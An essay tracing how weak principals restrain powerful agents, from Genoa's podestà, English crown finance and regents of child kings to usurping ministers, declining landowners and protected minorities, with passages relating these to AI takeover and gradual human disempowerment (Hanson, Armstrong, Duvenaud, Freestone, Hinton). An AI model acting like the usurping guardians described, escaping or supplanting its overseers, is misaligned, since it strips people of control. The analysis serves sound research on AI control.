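In twelfth-century Genoa, two powerful clans, the Maneciano and the Carmadino, each feared that the other would take over. Elected consuls governed the city, but the clans fought over the consulate from 1164 to 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194. Then the German emperor Henry VI demanded Genoese ships for his conquest of Sicily. The Carmadino refused to take part under the existing government, so the emperor's agent proposed a podestà, an outsider who would govern the city as judge, administrator and military commander. The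 first podestà died during the campaign. The Genoese chose his successor without asking the emperor, and went on hiring outsiders for about 150 years.

The economist Avner Greif (2006) argued in *Building a State* that the podestà brought peace because he was too weak to defeat either clan but strong enough to tip the balance between them. Some historians had thought the podestà was merely a professional administrator, and others that he was strong enough to force the clans to behave. Greif found neither explanation satisfactory, because an administrator would not have stopped a civil war, and a man who could subdue both clans could have made himself dictator.

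An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose each clan has 80 men and the podestà has 20, and each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the men. Peace is worth 450 to a clan, sole control of Genoa is worth 1,200, and each participant in a fight loses 100. Without a podestà, attacking the other clan is worth 0.5 × 1,200 − 100 = 500, which is more than peace. If the podestà joins the defenders, the attackers have 80 of the 180 men, and an attack is worth only 433, which is less than peace. His 20 men are enough to keep the peace, although they would have only a 20% chance of beating either clan on their own.

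The podestà must also prefer defending the city to taking a bribe. The attackers can promise him anything, but after they win they will give him only what he could get by fighting them. If control of Genoa is worth 1,000 to him, that is 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = 100. If he helps the defenders instead, he has a five-in-nine chance of keeping his wage. In general, he stays honest if

sW − c ≥ pV − c,

where W is his wage, V is what control of the city is worth to him, c is the cost of fighting, s is the chance that he and the defenders win together, and p is his chance of beating the attackers alone. With 20 men, his wage must be at least 360. The table shows what happens if he has more.

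| Podestà's men | His chance against one clan alone | Most a clan could credibly pay him | Attacking clan's chance if he defends | Lowest wage that keeps him honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 100 | 44% | 360 |
| 40 | 33% | 233 | 40% | 556 |
| 80 | 50% | 400 | 33% | 750 |

A podestà with a larger force deters the clans better, but he is also more expensive to keep honest and more dangerous to the city. In Greif's model, he helps a clan under attack only if it fights too, so it can't leave the fighting to him. In the example, the clan gets 150 if it resists alongside him and nothing if it surrenders.

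The model assumes that a clan can't reward the podestà in other ways, such as with a marriage or a share in a business. Genoa's rules were meant to prevent such rewards. The podestà usually served for one year. A council chosen by district selected him, so that no clan could control the choice. He and his close relatives could not marry, trade, buy property or socialise in Genoa. At first he moved his lodgings between quarters, because each clan dominated its own part of the city. When his term ended, he and his soldiers had to leave and stay away for several years.

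The podestà's pay also gave him a reason to keep the clans balanced, since he could expect to receive it only if no clan controlled the city when his term ended. Italian cities commonly held back part of a podestà's salary until he passed a final audit. In Genoa he had to stay for fifteen days after leaving office while auditors examined his conduct, and he paid any fines before he left the city. A good record could get him a job in another city. Genoa had to pay an honest podestà properly or it would have trouble hiring the next one.

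According to Greif, no podestà ever tried to seize Genoa. Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, twice the earlier rate, although peace was probably not the only cause. In Pisa, a rough comparison, the first podestà was a local count, and a leading Pisan clan soon took control of the office. In Verona, Ezzelino da Romano became podestà in 1226 and later ruled as a tyrant. He came from a powerful family with lands nearby, so he had the kind of local support that Genoa's rules were designed to exclude.

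Genoa's system kept the clans from fighting but left them armed, and as the city grew richer, control of it became more valuable. The clans kept fortifying their houses and feuding. One notary in the 1150s and 1160s wrote 88% of his overseas contracts in public places such as churches and markets. In 1186, between the civil wars, another wrote 90% of his in private places. The podestà never reversed the mistrust behind this change. Other families grew rich enough to raise their own armed factions, which upset the balance between the old clans. The system collapsed in 1339, and Genoa had thirty-nine revolts and civil wars over the next two centuries.

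### The English crown learns to borrow

A limit can also benefit the person it restrains. In seventeenth-century England, no court could make a king pay his debts, so few people lent to him willingly. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal, and the lenders were still waiting in 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

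A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay, but in a war he may care more about surviving the year than about his reputation. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 solved this commitment problem. After Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of loans. Parliament also gained the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Many members of Parliament were wealthy and had good reason to oppose a default.

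North and Weingast argued that William kept to these limits because Parliament had already removed two kings and because it gave him enough money for the war he wanted to fight against France. Parliament could not easily rob lenders either, because spending needed the agreement of both king and Parliament, and the courts were independent.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. The government paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6–8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. People were lending far more at lower rates, which suggests that they had come to trust the government.

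Later scholars have doubted that 1688 was the cause. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, describes two main objections. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found no sharp fall in interest rates at the Revolution, and English rates did not match the best on the continent until about 1730. Stephan Epstein and Patrick O'Brien argued that the important changes in taxation had come earlier, during the Civil War and the Restoration. Epstein thought England was belatedly copying financial methods its neighbours already used.

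Cox defended the importance of 1688 for a different reason, which was Parliament's new control over the crown's revenue and borrowing. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but Parliament gave William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then a year. Cox calculated that the revenue Parliament could cut off was worth about 7% of James's annual income and 69% of William and Mary's. Parliament also began to decide how much the crown could borrow. The loans it authorised rose from about 5% of royal income a year under James to 75% in the first years after the Revolution. They were still 46% in 1699–1700, when England was at peace, so war alone doesn't explain the change.

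Interest rates are also a poor guide to how far lenders trusted earlier kings. Lenders who distrust a king may refuse to lend at all, which leaves no rate to record. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, and had £29.6 million of it by 1715. Cox's evidence makes it hard to dismiss the Revolution, but it supports a narrower claim than North and Weingast's. The king had to keep returning to Parliament for money, and Parliament could punish him without deposing him. In time it began forcing out his ministers, which was even easier.

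### When limits hold

Everyone in a camp of thirty people knows who is giving orders, but the ruler of a kingdom can prepare to abuse his power in secret. It therefore helps to forbid an early step that he can't hide. After 1688 the English king could not keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Cox pointed out that a king who planned to crush Parliament would have had to break the law early, giving his opponents time to organise. In Venice, a doge who opened a foreign letter without his councillors gave a similar warning, long before anyone could prove treason.

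People who see a breach then need to expect that others will act with them. The Athenians could act together on a set date and the English through Parliament, but Parliament could do little unless the king called it. Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 to 1640, and North and Weingast note that new customs duties almost made him solvent. He had to summon it again only when he needed money for a war with the Scots.

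His case shows how much depends on whether the ruler needs the people who want to restrain him. Freestone, in *The perennial alignment problem*, applies this point to AI. He notes that Athens's rowers gained political power because the navy needed them, and cites research that oil-producing states are 50% more likely to have autocratic rulers. If machines take over the work of soldiers and officials, he argues, rulers will need their people less, and good values will be a poor substitute for control. Freestone chose these brief examples to support a warning, and one of them shows that being needed isn't enough. China's government still needs its citizens' taxes, but Freestone says it doesn't fear its citizens, because surveillance and selective repression make it hard for them to organise.

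## Guardians, regents and rulers in name only

A parliament can restrain a king because he needs its money. A child who inherits a crown or an estate is in a much weaker position, because someone more capable has to run it in the child's name. The child legally owns everything but can't judge the work, and usually can't dismiss the person doing it. Landowning families often left heirs too young to manage an estate, so lawyers had a lot of experience with the problem.

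### The lamb and the wolf

William Blackstone set out the English rules on guardianship in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), where he called a guardian a temporary parent. When the ward came of age at twenty-one, the guardian had to account for everything he had done on the ward's behalf and make good any losses caused by his neglect. Before then, anyone willing to act as the child's "next friend" could sue a dishonest guardian, and the Court of Chancery could remove him. Many guardians of large estates submitted accounts to the court every year to avoid later quarrels with the heir.

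The law also protected children from their own bad bargains. Most contracts a child made did not bind him, so nobody could get his land by talking him into selling it cheaply. Contracts for food, clothes, medicine and teaching did bind him, since otherwise few people would have sold him these on credit.

For land held in socage, the ordinary tenure that carried no military duties, the guardian had to be the child's nearest relative among those who could not inherit the land. If the estate came from the father, for example, the mother's brother could be guardian, because he could never inherit it. Lawyers read this rule strictly. The *Deputy Commissary's Guide within the Province of Maryland* (1774) barred even a half-brother, who could not inherit from the child directly, because an uncle might inherit first and the half-brother might then inherit from the uncle.

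Roman law did the opposite and made the next heir the child's guardian, expecting him to take good care of an estate he would one day own. Blackstone objected that this guardian would gain from the child's death. Sir John Fortescue, a former chief justice, had compared the Roman arrangement in about 1470 to handing a lamb to a wolf. But the Roman rule had some merit, because an uncle who can never inherit has little reason to repair the barns. English law relied on the guardian's accounts to address this problem.

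England also had a much harsher kind of guardianship. When a tenant who owed military service died leaving a young heir, his lord took over the land, kept the profits without accounting for them, and could sell the right to arrange the heir's marriage. This tempted lords to strip the estate before the heir grew up, so the barons used Magna Carta to limit the practice. Kings kept selling wardships until Parliament abolished the system in the mid-seventeenth century.

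### A regent who could inherit

These safeguards depended on a court above the guardian. Chancery got its authority over children from the crown, so it could hardly supervise the guardian of a child king.

The English lords twice avoided giving one man full power to rule for a child king. Richard II became king in 1377, aged ten, and Unofficial Royalty's *Protectors and Regents of England* notes that there was no regency. Councils governed instead, and the first of them left out the king's most powerful uncle, John of Gaunt. In 1422 Henry V left a nine-month-old son and a will that seemed to put his brother Humphrey, duke of Gloucester, in charge. Humphrey apparently wanted the powers of a guardian in Roman law, who would have answered only to the king once the king grew up. The lords refused and made him protector, with limited powers, while a council did most of the governing. His office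 ended when the boy was crowned at seven.

Edward IV died in April 1483, leaving a twelve-year-old heir, Edward V. The boy's governor was his mother's brother, Earl Rivers. Rivers could never inherit the crown, so he was the kind of guardian that the socage rule favoured. But his family, the Woodvilles, could still gain offices and lands, and many nobles distrusted them. Edward IV's brother Richard, duke of Gloucester, was the nearest adult male heir after Edward V and his younger brother. Richard stopped the young king's party on its way to London, arrested Rivers and became protector.

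The council planned to crown Edward V in June, which might have ended Richard's office, as a coronation had ended Humphrey's. Once grown, the king might also have wanted revenge for his uncle Rivers. Richard had good reason to fear giving power back. He had Rivers executed, had preachers declare Edward IV's children illegitimate, and took the throne on 26 June. Edward V and his brother vanished in the Tower of London that summer. Most historians think Richard had them killed, though nobody has proved it.

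### Does a child king want clever ministers?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that smarter agents would leave the child worse off, and suspected the opposite. The example was part of his reply to Paul Christiano's fear that capable AI systems would end up with most of the influence over the future.

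Hanson assumed that losses to agents grow roughly in line with the value of what they do. Suppose a dull minister raises 100 a year for the crown, a brilliant one raises 200, and each keeps a tenth. The brilliant one keeps twice as much, but the child ruler gets 180 instead of 90. Hanson's list of things that economists had found to make agents harder to control included hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate, but not intelligence. Most of these economists' models assume perfectly rational agents, yet predict only modest losses.

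Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, using Edward V and two other monarchs as examples. In 1629 the chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. In 1898 the Empress Dowager Cixi, who had been regent for the Guangxu Emperor of China, put him under house arrest at 27 after he tried to introduce reforms. Armstrong argued that Hanson's economists had studied agents who worked under strong institutions, where courts and rivals punish the worst abuses. He thought most of that research was irrelevant without such institutions. A commenter on the post added that a model in which everyone is perfectly rational can't show what happens as one side gets cleverer.

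Another commenter objected that Armstrong had picked cases that ended badly, and asked whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adults do. Armstrong replied that he had mainly used child rulers because Hanson had, and that he had chosen depositions as an example of an agency problem that economists rarely, if ever, list.

In *Child Kingship in England, Scotland, France, and Germany* (2017), the historian Emily Ward studied seven boys who became king between about 1050 and 1250. Only two faced a serious and sustained attempt to replace them as king, and both disputes had more to do with the previous reign than with the boy's age. Henry III of England, for instance, inherited King John's war with the barons and the French prince they supported.

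Rebels more often wanted to replace the guardians. In 1062 the archbishop of Cologne lured eleven-year-old Henry IV of Germany onto a boat and sailed away with him, taking control of the government from Henry's mother. Ward saw such kidnappings as a sign that nobles accepted the boy as king, since they needed him to make their orders lawful.

None of the seven lost his throne as a boy or was later murdered, but seven cases are too few to be very reassuring. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 and found that murder caused 15% of the deaths, Cambridge University reported. At that rate, seven kings picked at random would have about a one-in-three chance of all escaping murder.

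Kokkonen and Sundell's much larger study of European monarchs found, in one analysis, that a monarch's risk of being overthrown rose by about 2% for each year of age at accession, so those who took the throne younger were slightly safer. The link was no longer statistically significant when they counted depositions differently, and most of the monarchs were adults. Still, their figures don't suggest that youth was a great danger in itself.

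The danger to child rulers also changed over time. Ward's *Minor Monarchs*, in History Today, counts nearly a hundred rulers in Europe and Byzantium between 500 and 1500 who succeeded before the age of fifteen. In the early centuries, relatives often killed boy heirs. After the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, his brothers murdered two of his sons to stop the boys claiming a share of power. By the eleventh century such killings were rarer, partly because inheritance customs left fewer adult relatives with a competing claim.

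Hanson's conclusion therefore looks about right for the average child king in later medieval Europe, although his imaginary monarch chose the agents and real child kings seldom did. Armstrong was right that the outcome depended on more than the agent's ability. Henry III's guardian, William Marshal, was about seventy and one of the best soldiers of his time. He defeated the French prince's supporters at Lincoln in 1217 and gave up the post two years later, when he was dying. Richard of Gloucester was also a capable soldier and administrator, but Marshal, unlike Richard, had no claim to the throne, and his sons would need the king's goodwill.

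A ward who grows up can also punish a bad guardian. Edward III became king at fourteen in 1327, after his mother, Isabella, and her lover, Roger Mortimer, overthrew his father. A cousin was officially his guardian, but Isabella and Mortimer held the power. In 1330 Edward and a few friends surprised Mortimer at night in Nottingham Castle, and Edward had him executed. Fear of punishment might make a guardian behave better, but it might also give him a reason never to hand over power.

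### From minister to master

The mayor of the palace originally ran a Frankish king's household. During the seventh century, several Merovingian kings came to the throne as children. The mayors governed for them and handed out land and offices in their names, so ambitious men came to depend on the mayor for advancement. The position gradually became hereditary. After Pippin of Herstal won the battle of Tertry in 687, his family was the strongest in the kingdom.

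Taking the crown was still dangerous. Grimoald, an earlier mayor from the same family, was captured and killed by his enemies after apparently putting his own son on one of the Frankish thrones in the 650s. His successors were more careful. Charles Martel governed without a king from 737, but after he died his sons faced revolts, and in 743 they put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne. In 751, with the pope's approval, Charles's son Pippin the Short sent Childeric to a monastery and became king himself.

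Einhard described the last Merovingians as long-haired puppets who owned one poor estate and travelled by ox-cart, but he wrote for the new dynasty and had good reason to exaggerate. Surviving judgements show that Childebert III, who died in 711, ruled against the sons of the mayor of the palace in property disputes. The kings probably lost power later and more slowly than Einhard implied.

The caliphs in Baghdad lost their power within a few years. In 936 the caliph al-Radi, who could not pay his troops, gave control of the army and taxes to a single commander. The Buyids, a family of soldiers from northern Iran, took Baghdad and that position in 945. Within weeks their leader, Mu'izz al-Dawla, deposed the caliph al-Mustakfi, who was later blinded, and replaced him with al-Mustakfi's cousin al-Muti. Al-Muti received a fixed allowance and kept the title of caliph for 28 years.

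The Buyids were Shia Muslims, so they did not think al-Muti's family had any right to be caliphs. According to a story in later chronicles, Mu'izz al-Dawla considered appointing a descendant of Ali, whom his men would have accepted as the rightful leader. An adviser warned him that his soldiers would kill the present caliph if he told them to, but would kill Mu'izz al-Dawla himself if a caliph they believed in ordered it. The conversation may be invented, but the reasoning is sound, because a usurper is safest with a figurehead who has the public's respect but no authority over the usurper's own troops.

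Japan's emperors had lost much of their power to regents before there were shoguns. The Fujiwara family married its daughters to emperors and governed on behalf of the grandsons. In 1192 the warlord Minamoto no Yoritomo received the title of shogun, in theory the emperor's military commander, and with a few interruptions shoguns dominated the government until 1867. Yoritomo's successors soon became figureheads themselves. His widow's family, the Hojo, ruled as regents for shoguns who were often children. These shoguns were formally the servants of emperors who had little power of their own.

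### What the old title was worth

A usurper who keeps the old ruler as a figurehead also keeps the obedience that people already give to the ruler's name. He also avoids inviting challengers. If a mayor of the palace could become king through strength alone, so could any other strong man, and Pippin asked for the pope's approval partly to show that his own case was different. A figurehead also cost little. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the imperial court eventually had lands yielding about 30,000 *koku* of rice a year, roughly enough to feed 30,000 people, while the shoguns' own lands yielded about four million *koku*.

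The title-holder got an income, ceremonial respect and some safety. This safety protected the dynasty more than any one member, as al-Mustakfi learned, because a usurper could replace a ruler with a more compliant cousin. The income depended on others being willing to pay it. Emperor Go-Kashiwabara succeeded to the throne in 1500, during Japan's civil wars, but waited 21 years for his enthronement ceremony for lack of money.

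A family that kept its title also kept a chance of recovering power. The caliphs regained control of much of Iraq in the twelfth century, when the Seljuk Turks, who had replaced the Buyids, were quarrelling among themselves. In 1868 the shogun's opponents took over Japan in the name of the Emperor Meiji, but he was fifteen and they did most of the governing. Pippin denied King Childeric any chance of recovering power by having his long hair, the mark of a Merovingian, cut off.

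### Britain's landowners

A whole class can also keep its formal position while others overtake it. In the eighteenth century, Britain's great landowners had most of the wealth and controlled Parliament, but they did not build most of the factories. Factory owners often started small and reinvested their profits, so they had little need for the landowners' money.

Many landowners nevertheless profited from industry for about a century, because they had coal under their fields and growing cities needed their land. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880. In the 1870s fewer than 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land.

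Landowners' incomes fell when railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. The price of wheat in Britain more than halved between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell too. Landowners who had mines or city property were much better protected than those who had only farms.

Landowners gave up political power in stages. In 1832 Parliament extended the vote to many middle-class men, and in 1846 a Parliament made up mostly of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept grain prices high. Further reforms gave the vote to most working men by 1884. But aristocrats still filled many cabinet posts, and the House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats, could still block any bill.

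In 1909 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, David Lloyd George, proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for pensions and warships. The House of Lords rejected the budget. The government fought two elections over the issue and got the king to promise to create hundreds of new peers if necessary. Faced with that threat, the Lords passed the Parliament Act in August 1911 by 131 votes to 114. The act let them delay tax bills for only a month and most other bills for about two years, but most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999.

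### Gradual disempowerment

Wiblin asked David Duvenaud why people who owned all the AI systems would not simply get rich from them. Duvenaud answered that the aristocrats, for all they owned, had ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. This is too simple, because many landowners grew richer until the 1870s, although their share of the national wealth was shrinking. Their case is better evidence that owners can lose political power than that they quickly lose their money.

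*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Duvenaud wrote with Jan Kulveit and others, argues that people could lose control of the future without any sudden leap in AI or any openly hostile system. Like Freestone, Duvenaud and his co-authors think rulers will have less reason to treat people well once they can replace them with machines. They expect the same of businesses, which now need people as workers and customers. People who lose influence in one area can then lose it in others, for example if companies that have replaced their workers use the profits to lobby for favorable laws. The paper recommends limiting how fast AI gains influence and finding ways to strengthen human influence.

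In the interview, Duvenaud said he expected a long, comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments. The danger would come later, when land or energy ran short. A family living on an acre might then seem "criminally decadent" to a government that could use the same resources to run millions of digital minds. Lloyd George's joke about the duke was a mild version of the same complaint. Duvenaud called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument and admitted that people might keep a small share of the wealth forever. He still put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%.

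*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Events did interrupt the process in Britain, where Parliament changed the voting laws several times and governments chose not to tax cheap grain when France and Germany did. A gradual decline gives people time to react, but the landowners had a century and mostly used it to give up their influence in an orderly way.

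Some people reply that a peaceful decline of this kind might be acceptable. They argue that the aristocrats were individuals with different interests, not a single body that had to defend its power. Many profited from industry, and some eventually came to care more about the welfare of ordinary people than about their own rank. People might likewise come to regard AI systems as worthy successors, and some writers who see them this way propose deliberately handing over control. Critics answer that anyone can learn to approve of whoever wins, so approval afterwards is weak evidence that the outcome was good.

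The British case was also unusually gentle. Revolutions stripped French nobles of their privileges and Russian nobles of their estates, and some of the French nobles were executed. British landowners remained citizens under the same laws as everyone else, and they could take jobs in banks or marry their sons to the daughters of American millionaires. Duvenaud, by contrast, was describing a future in which people would have no useful work to turn to.

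### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, offered a more hopeful example at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and he suggested that developers should try to build something like a maternal instinct into AI. Richard Ngo had made a similar proposal a month earlier in his workshop talk on parents and children.

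A baby can make its mother get up at three in the morning, but it has no say in where the family lives or what she does for a living. She is better described as a good guardian who wants to look after the baby's interests. Whether the example is useful depends on why she wants to.

Part of the answer is evolution. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative if

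rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related, which is ½ for a parent and child. Care of this kind has limits. Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a mother is equally related to all her children, while each child is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. Suppose that another month of nursing is worth 6 to a baby but costs a future full sibling 10. The mother does better to stop. The baby shares half its genes with that sibling, so the cost counts as only 5 from its side, and it does better if she goes on.

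An AI system shares no genes with anyone, so developers would have to produce care some other way. Adoptive parents and rats both show that care doesn't require kinship. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid newborn pups, but in the 1960s the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt found that most began to look after pups after living with them for about a week. They started sooner if he and Joseph Terkel injected them with blood plasma from rats that had just given birth. Familiarity and hormones can therefore set off behaviour that evolved for the animal's own young. But the rats already had brains that could respond to these triggers, and nobody knows how to give an AI system an equivalent that would last as it became more capable.

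Even real mothers have aims besides their children's interests. Henry III's mother, Isabella of Angoulême, left England soon after his coronation to govern her own lands in France. Ward argued that she kept working for his interests there, and that historians have been too quick to accuse her of abandoning him. The Byzantine empress Irene is harder to defend. She became regent for her nine-year-old son, Constantine VI, in 780 and was reluctant to give up power when he grew up. In 797 she had him blinded and ruled alone.

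English law did not rely entirely on parental love either. Blackstone wrote that if someone left land to a child, the father was the natural guardian but still had to account to the child for the profits.

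## Hosting minorities with scarce skills

Unlike guardians, merchants and bankers from a religious minority were usually under the power of the people who depended on them. Rulers and townspeople needed their skills but could expel them.

These minorities had scarce skills because of their education, legal position and contacts. Judaism had required boys to go to school since about the first century, so most Jewish men in medieval Europe could read, while few of their neighbours could. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, but in 1215 a church council barred Jews only from charging too much. Guilds kept Jews out of most crafts. Partly as a result, moneylending and insurance made up 71% of the Jewish occupations on record in German towns between 1350 and 1519, as Becker and Pascali found in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict* (2018). Muslim merchants in India had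 markets and contacts in Arabia. The French Protestants (Huguenots) who fled to Prussia had learned their trades in French workshops. Other people could do the same work once they had the same advantages, and a minority could then be in danger.

### Charters, taxes and expulsions

In 1084 the bishop of Speyer, on the Rhine, invited Jews to settle there because he thought they would make the town a thousand times more glorious. His charter gave them a walled quarter, a burial ground, and the right to trade and to judge their own disputes, in return for a yearly payment. Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, cite the invitation as an example of rulers encouraging Jewish settlement to develop their economies.

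Twelve years later, crusaders attacked the Jews of the Rhineland. The next bishop of Speyer used his men to protect them, and about eleven Jews died. In Mainz the archbishop's men fled, and about a thousand died.

Kings later claimed that Jews were "serfs of the exchequer" who had submitted to the crown in return for protection, and that the crown could therefore tax them as it liked. People at the time compared them to sponges, because they soaked up money from borrowers as interest and the king then squeezed it out of them. This gave the king revenue without openly taxing his other subjects, and the borrowers blamed the lender.

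The Church's ban gave Jewish lenders something like a monopoly, but they still had competitors. Italian lenders known as Lombards obtained similar privileges in some German cities, and rich Catholic families such as the Fuggers disguised the interest on their loans.

No court could make a king honour a charter, so every grant of protection had a commitment problem. Edward I of England taxed the Jews heavily and banned them from lending at interest in 1275. By 1290 they were too poor to pay much in tax, and he expelled them. Parliament, which wanted them gone, granted him a tax that raised about £116,000. Some cities gave only temporary permits. Cologne declined in 1423 to renew its Jews' permit and made them leave the following year. Many expulsions were short because the ruler missed the revenue and invited the same community back.

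### Cold summers and weak kings

Anderson and colleagues studied when this protection broke down. They collected 1,366 attacks on Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800, of which 821 were expulsions. They compared these with summer temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings and other evidence. Cold summers damaged the harvest, and hungry people often blamed the Jews or saw them as easy to rob.

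In an average five-year period, a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of being attacked or expelled. At that rate, about one in three communities would be attacked or expelled at least once in a century. After five years that were a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the risk rose to between 3% and 3.5%. Excluding the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497 makes the effect about half as large. Since persecution can't change the weather, cold summers were probably a cause, though only one of many in societies that were already hostile to Jews.

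A minority that served a ruler's finances was in most danger where the ruler's authority was weak. In 1315 the French king let Jews return to France on condition that they lent money and served the crown's finances. The harvest failed that year and several times afterwards. In 1320 a peasant movement known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles and then killed Jews across the south. The king's officers protected Jews where they could, but the attackers massacred them wherever royal authority was weak. According to the historian David Nirenberg, the attackers understood that heavy taxes on Jews were an indirect tax on Christians.

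A VoxEU account of an earlier version of the study reported that weather had no discernible effect on expulsions after 1600. Anderson and colleagues thought stronger states and better-connected markets were partly responsible for the long decline in persecution.

But a strong ruler could also persecute Jews. The English crown in 1290 and the Spanish crown in 1492 were powerful by the standards of their time, which helped them expel a whole Jewish population at once. The study is good evidence that strong states protected Jews better after bad harvests, but weaker evidence that Jews were safer in them overall.

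### Muslim traders in Indian ports

A minority needed less protection from rulers if its neighbours wanted it to stay, and *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) explains when they would. If a local weaver and a foreign weaver sell cloth in the same town, the local weaver gains by frightening the foreigner away. The foreigner is also more likely to leave than another local would be, because he has somewhere else to go. But if the foreigner ships the local weaver's cloth overseas, the local weaver loses that market by frightening him away. Being able to leave therefore helps people whom others need, but makes competitors more tempting to attack.

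Jha argued that being needed protects a minority for long only if the locals can't copy or seize what makes it useful. The minority must also share the gains, because otherwise the locals have reason to rob a few rich outsiders in a bad year.

Muslim merchants in India's ports met these conditions from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca supported an enormous textile market that was closed to non-Muslims. Hindus could copy an overland trade route by passing goods along in short stages, but most sea routes could not be divided this way. Any Muslim could follow the pilgrims and start trading, so the merchants competed with one another and local people got better prices.

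The benefits of hosting a minority could outweigh bitter memories. In 1026 Mahmud of Ghazni, a Muslim ruler from Afghanistan, sacked the great Hindu temple at Somnath and killed many people there. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted land in the neighbouring port to a Muslim trader from Hormuz, because they expected a Muslim colony to bring them trade and taxes.

To see whether the effect lasted, Jha counted riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950, long after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of overseas trade.

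| Towns | Number of towns | Average riots per town, 1850–1950 | Share with at least one riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 0.14 | 10% |
| Natural harbours that were not medieval ports | 53 | 0.93 | 17% |
| All towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 1.12 | 42% |

The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than the other towns, and both traits usually go with more violence. But in a comparison of 248 towns, adjusted for geography, medieval ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns. From 1950 to 1995 they had about half as many. Most of the ports still had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995.

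Merchants might have chosen towns that were already peaceful. To check this, Jha used inlets in the medieval coastline, which sheltered ships from the monsoon but had no obvious connection with how tolerant the inhabitants were. These estimates mostly point the same way but are too imprecise to settle the question. Other comparisons are more helpful. The thirteen medieval ports that had silted up by 1901 also had fewer riots, so continuing trade can't be the explanation. Ports that were active in 1907 didn't have fewer riots unless they had also been medieval ports. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could do the same business as Muslims, had more riots than other towns.

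Ahmadabad and Surat, less than 140 miles apart, have similar proportions of Muslims. In Ahmadabad, a former capital, Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the court's business, and people lived in 356 separate enclosures whose gates they barred at night. Surat was a port where Muslim merchants settled among Hindus, paid for clinics open to everyone and kept to trades that Hindus tended to avoid. During the riots of 2002, more than 324 people died in Ahmadabad, while Surat had much less violence.

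Jha contrasted these ports with modern Indonesia and East Africa, where Chinese and South Asian merchants traded through family and community networks that outsiders could not join. A small group kept most of the profit and often paid politicians for protection. This gave the politicians a reason to allow occasional attacks, which reminded the merchants that they needed protection.

### When the majority learns to lend

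After the Reformation began in 1517, the skills of the Jewish minority became less scarce in Protestant cities. Protestants were more willing than Catholics to allow lending at interest, and they encouraged schooling, so Jews in their cities faced more competition. In Catholic cities, the Church's ban on lending at interest still kept most Christians out of moneylending.

Becker and Pascali compared 1,298 German cities in the two centuries before and after 1500. In an average century, 13% of them killed or expelled Jews. Before the Reformation, such attacks were more common in the cities that would stay Catholic. Afterward this reversed, and the risk in Protestant cities rose by 5.2 percentage points relative to Catholic ones. Almost all of the shift occurred in cities where Jews had been moneylenders before 1500.

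Martin Luther's preaching is an alternative explanation, since he called on rulers to burn synagogues and drive the Jews out. But the shift was larger under Calvinist rulers, even though John Calvin wrote much less about Jews than Luther did. Calvin was also more tolerant of lending at interest, which suggests that competition mattered. The test is imperfect because a ruler could become Calvinist while his subjects remained Lutheran.

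Becker and Pascali had no direct measure of competition just after the Reformation, because their main source on Jewish lending stops in 1519. By the late nineteenth century, Jews did have a smaller share of banking in Protestant parts of Prussia than in Catholic parts. The effect of schooling is less clear, because whether a city had a school did not explain the change, and Christian merchants had known how to read and keep accounts long before Luther.

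Spain's Christian population gained these skills when many Jews converted, often under threat, during the century before 1492. According to Jha, the converts could do the administrative work that Spanish rulers had relied on Jews to do, which made it easier to expel those who had not converted. Ottoman officials encouraged the expelled Jews to settle in ports such as Salonica, where their links to Atlantic trade were new and useful.

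### Huguenots in Prussia

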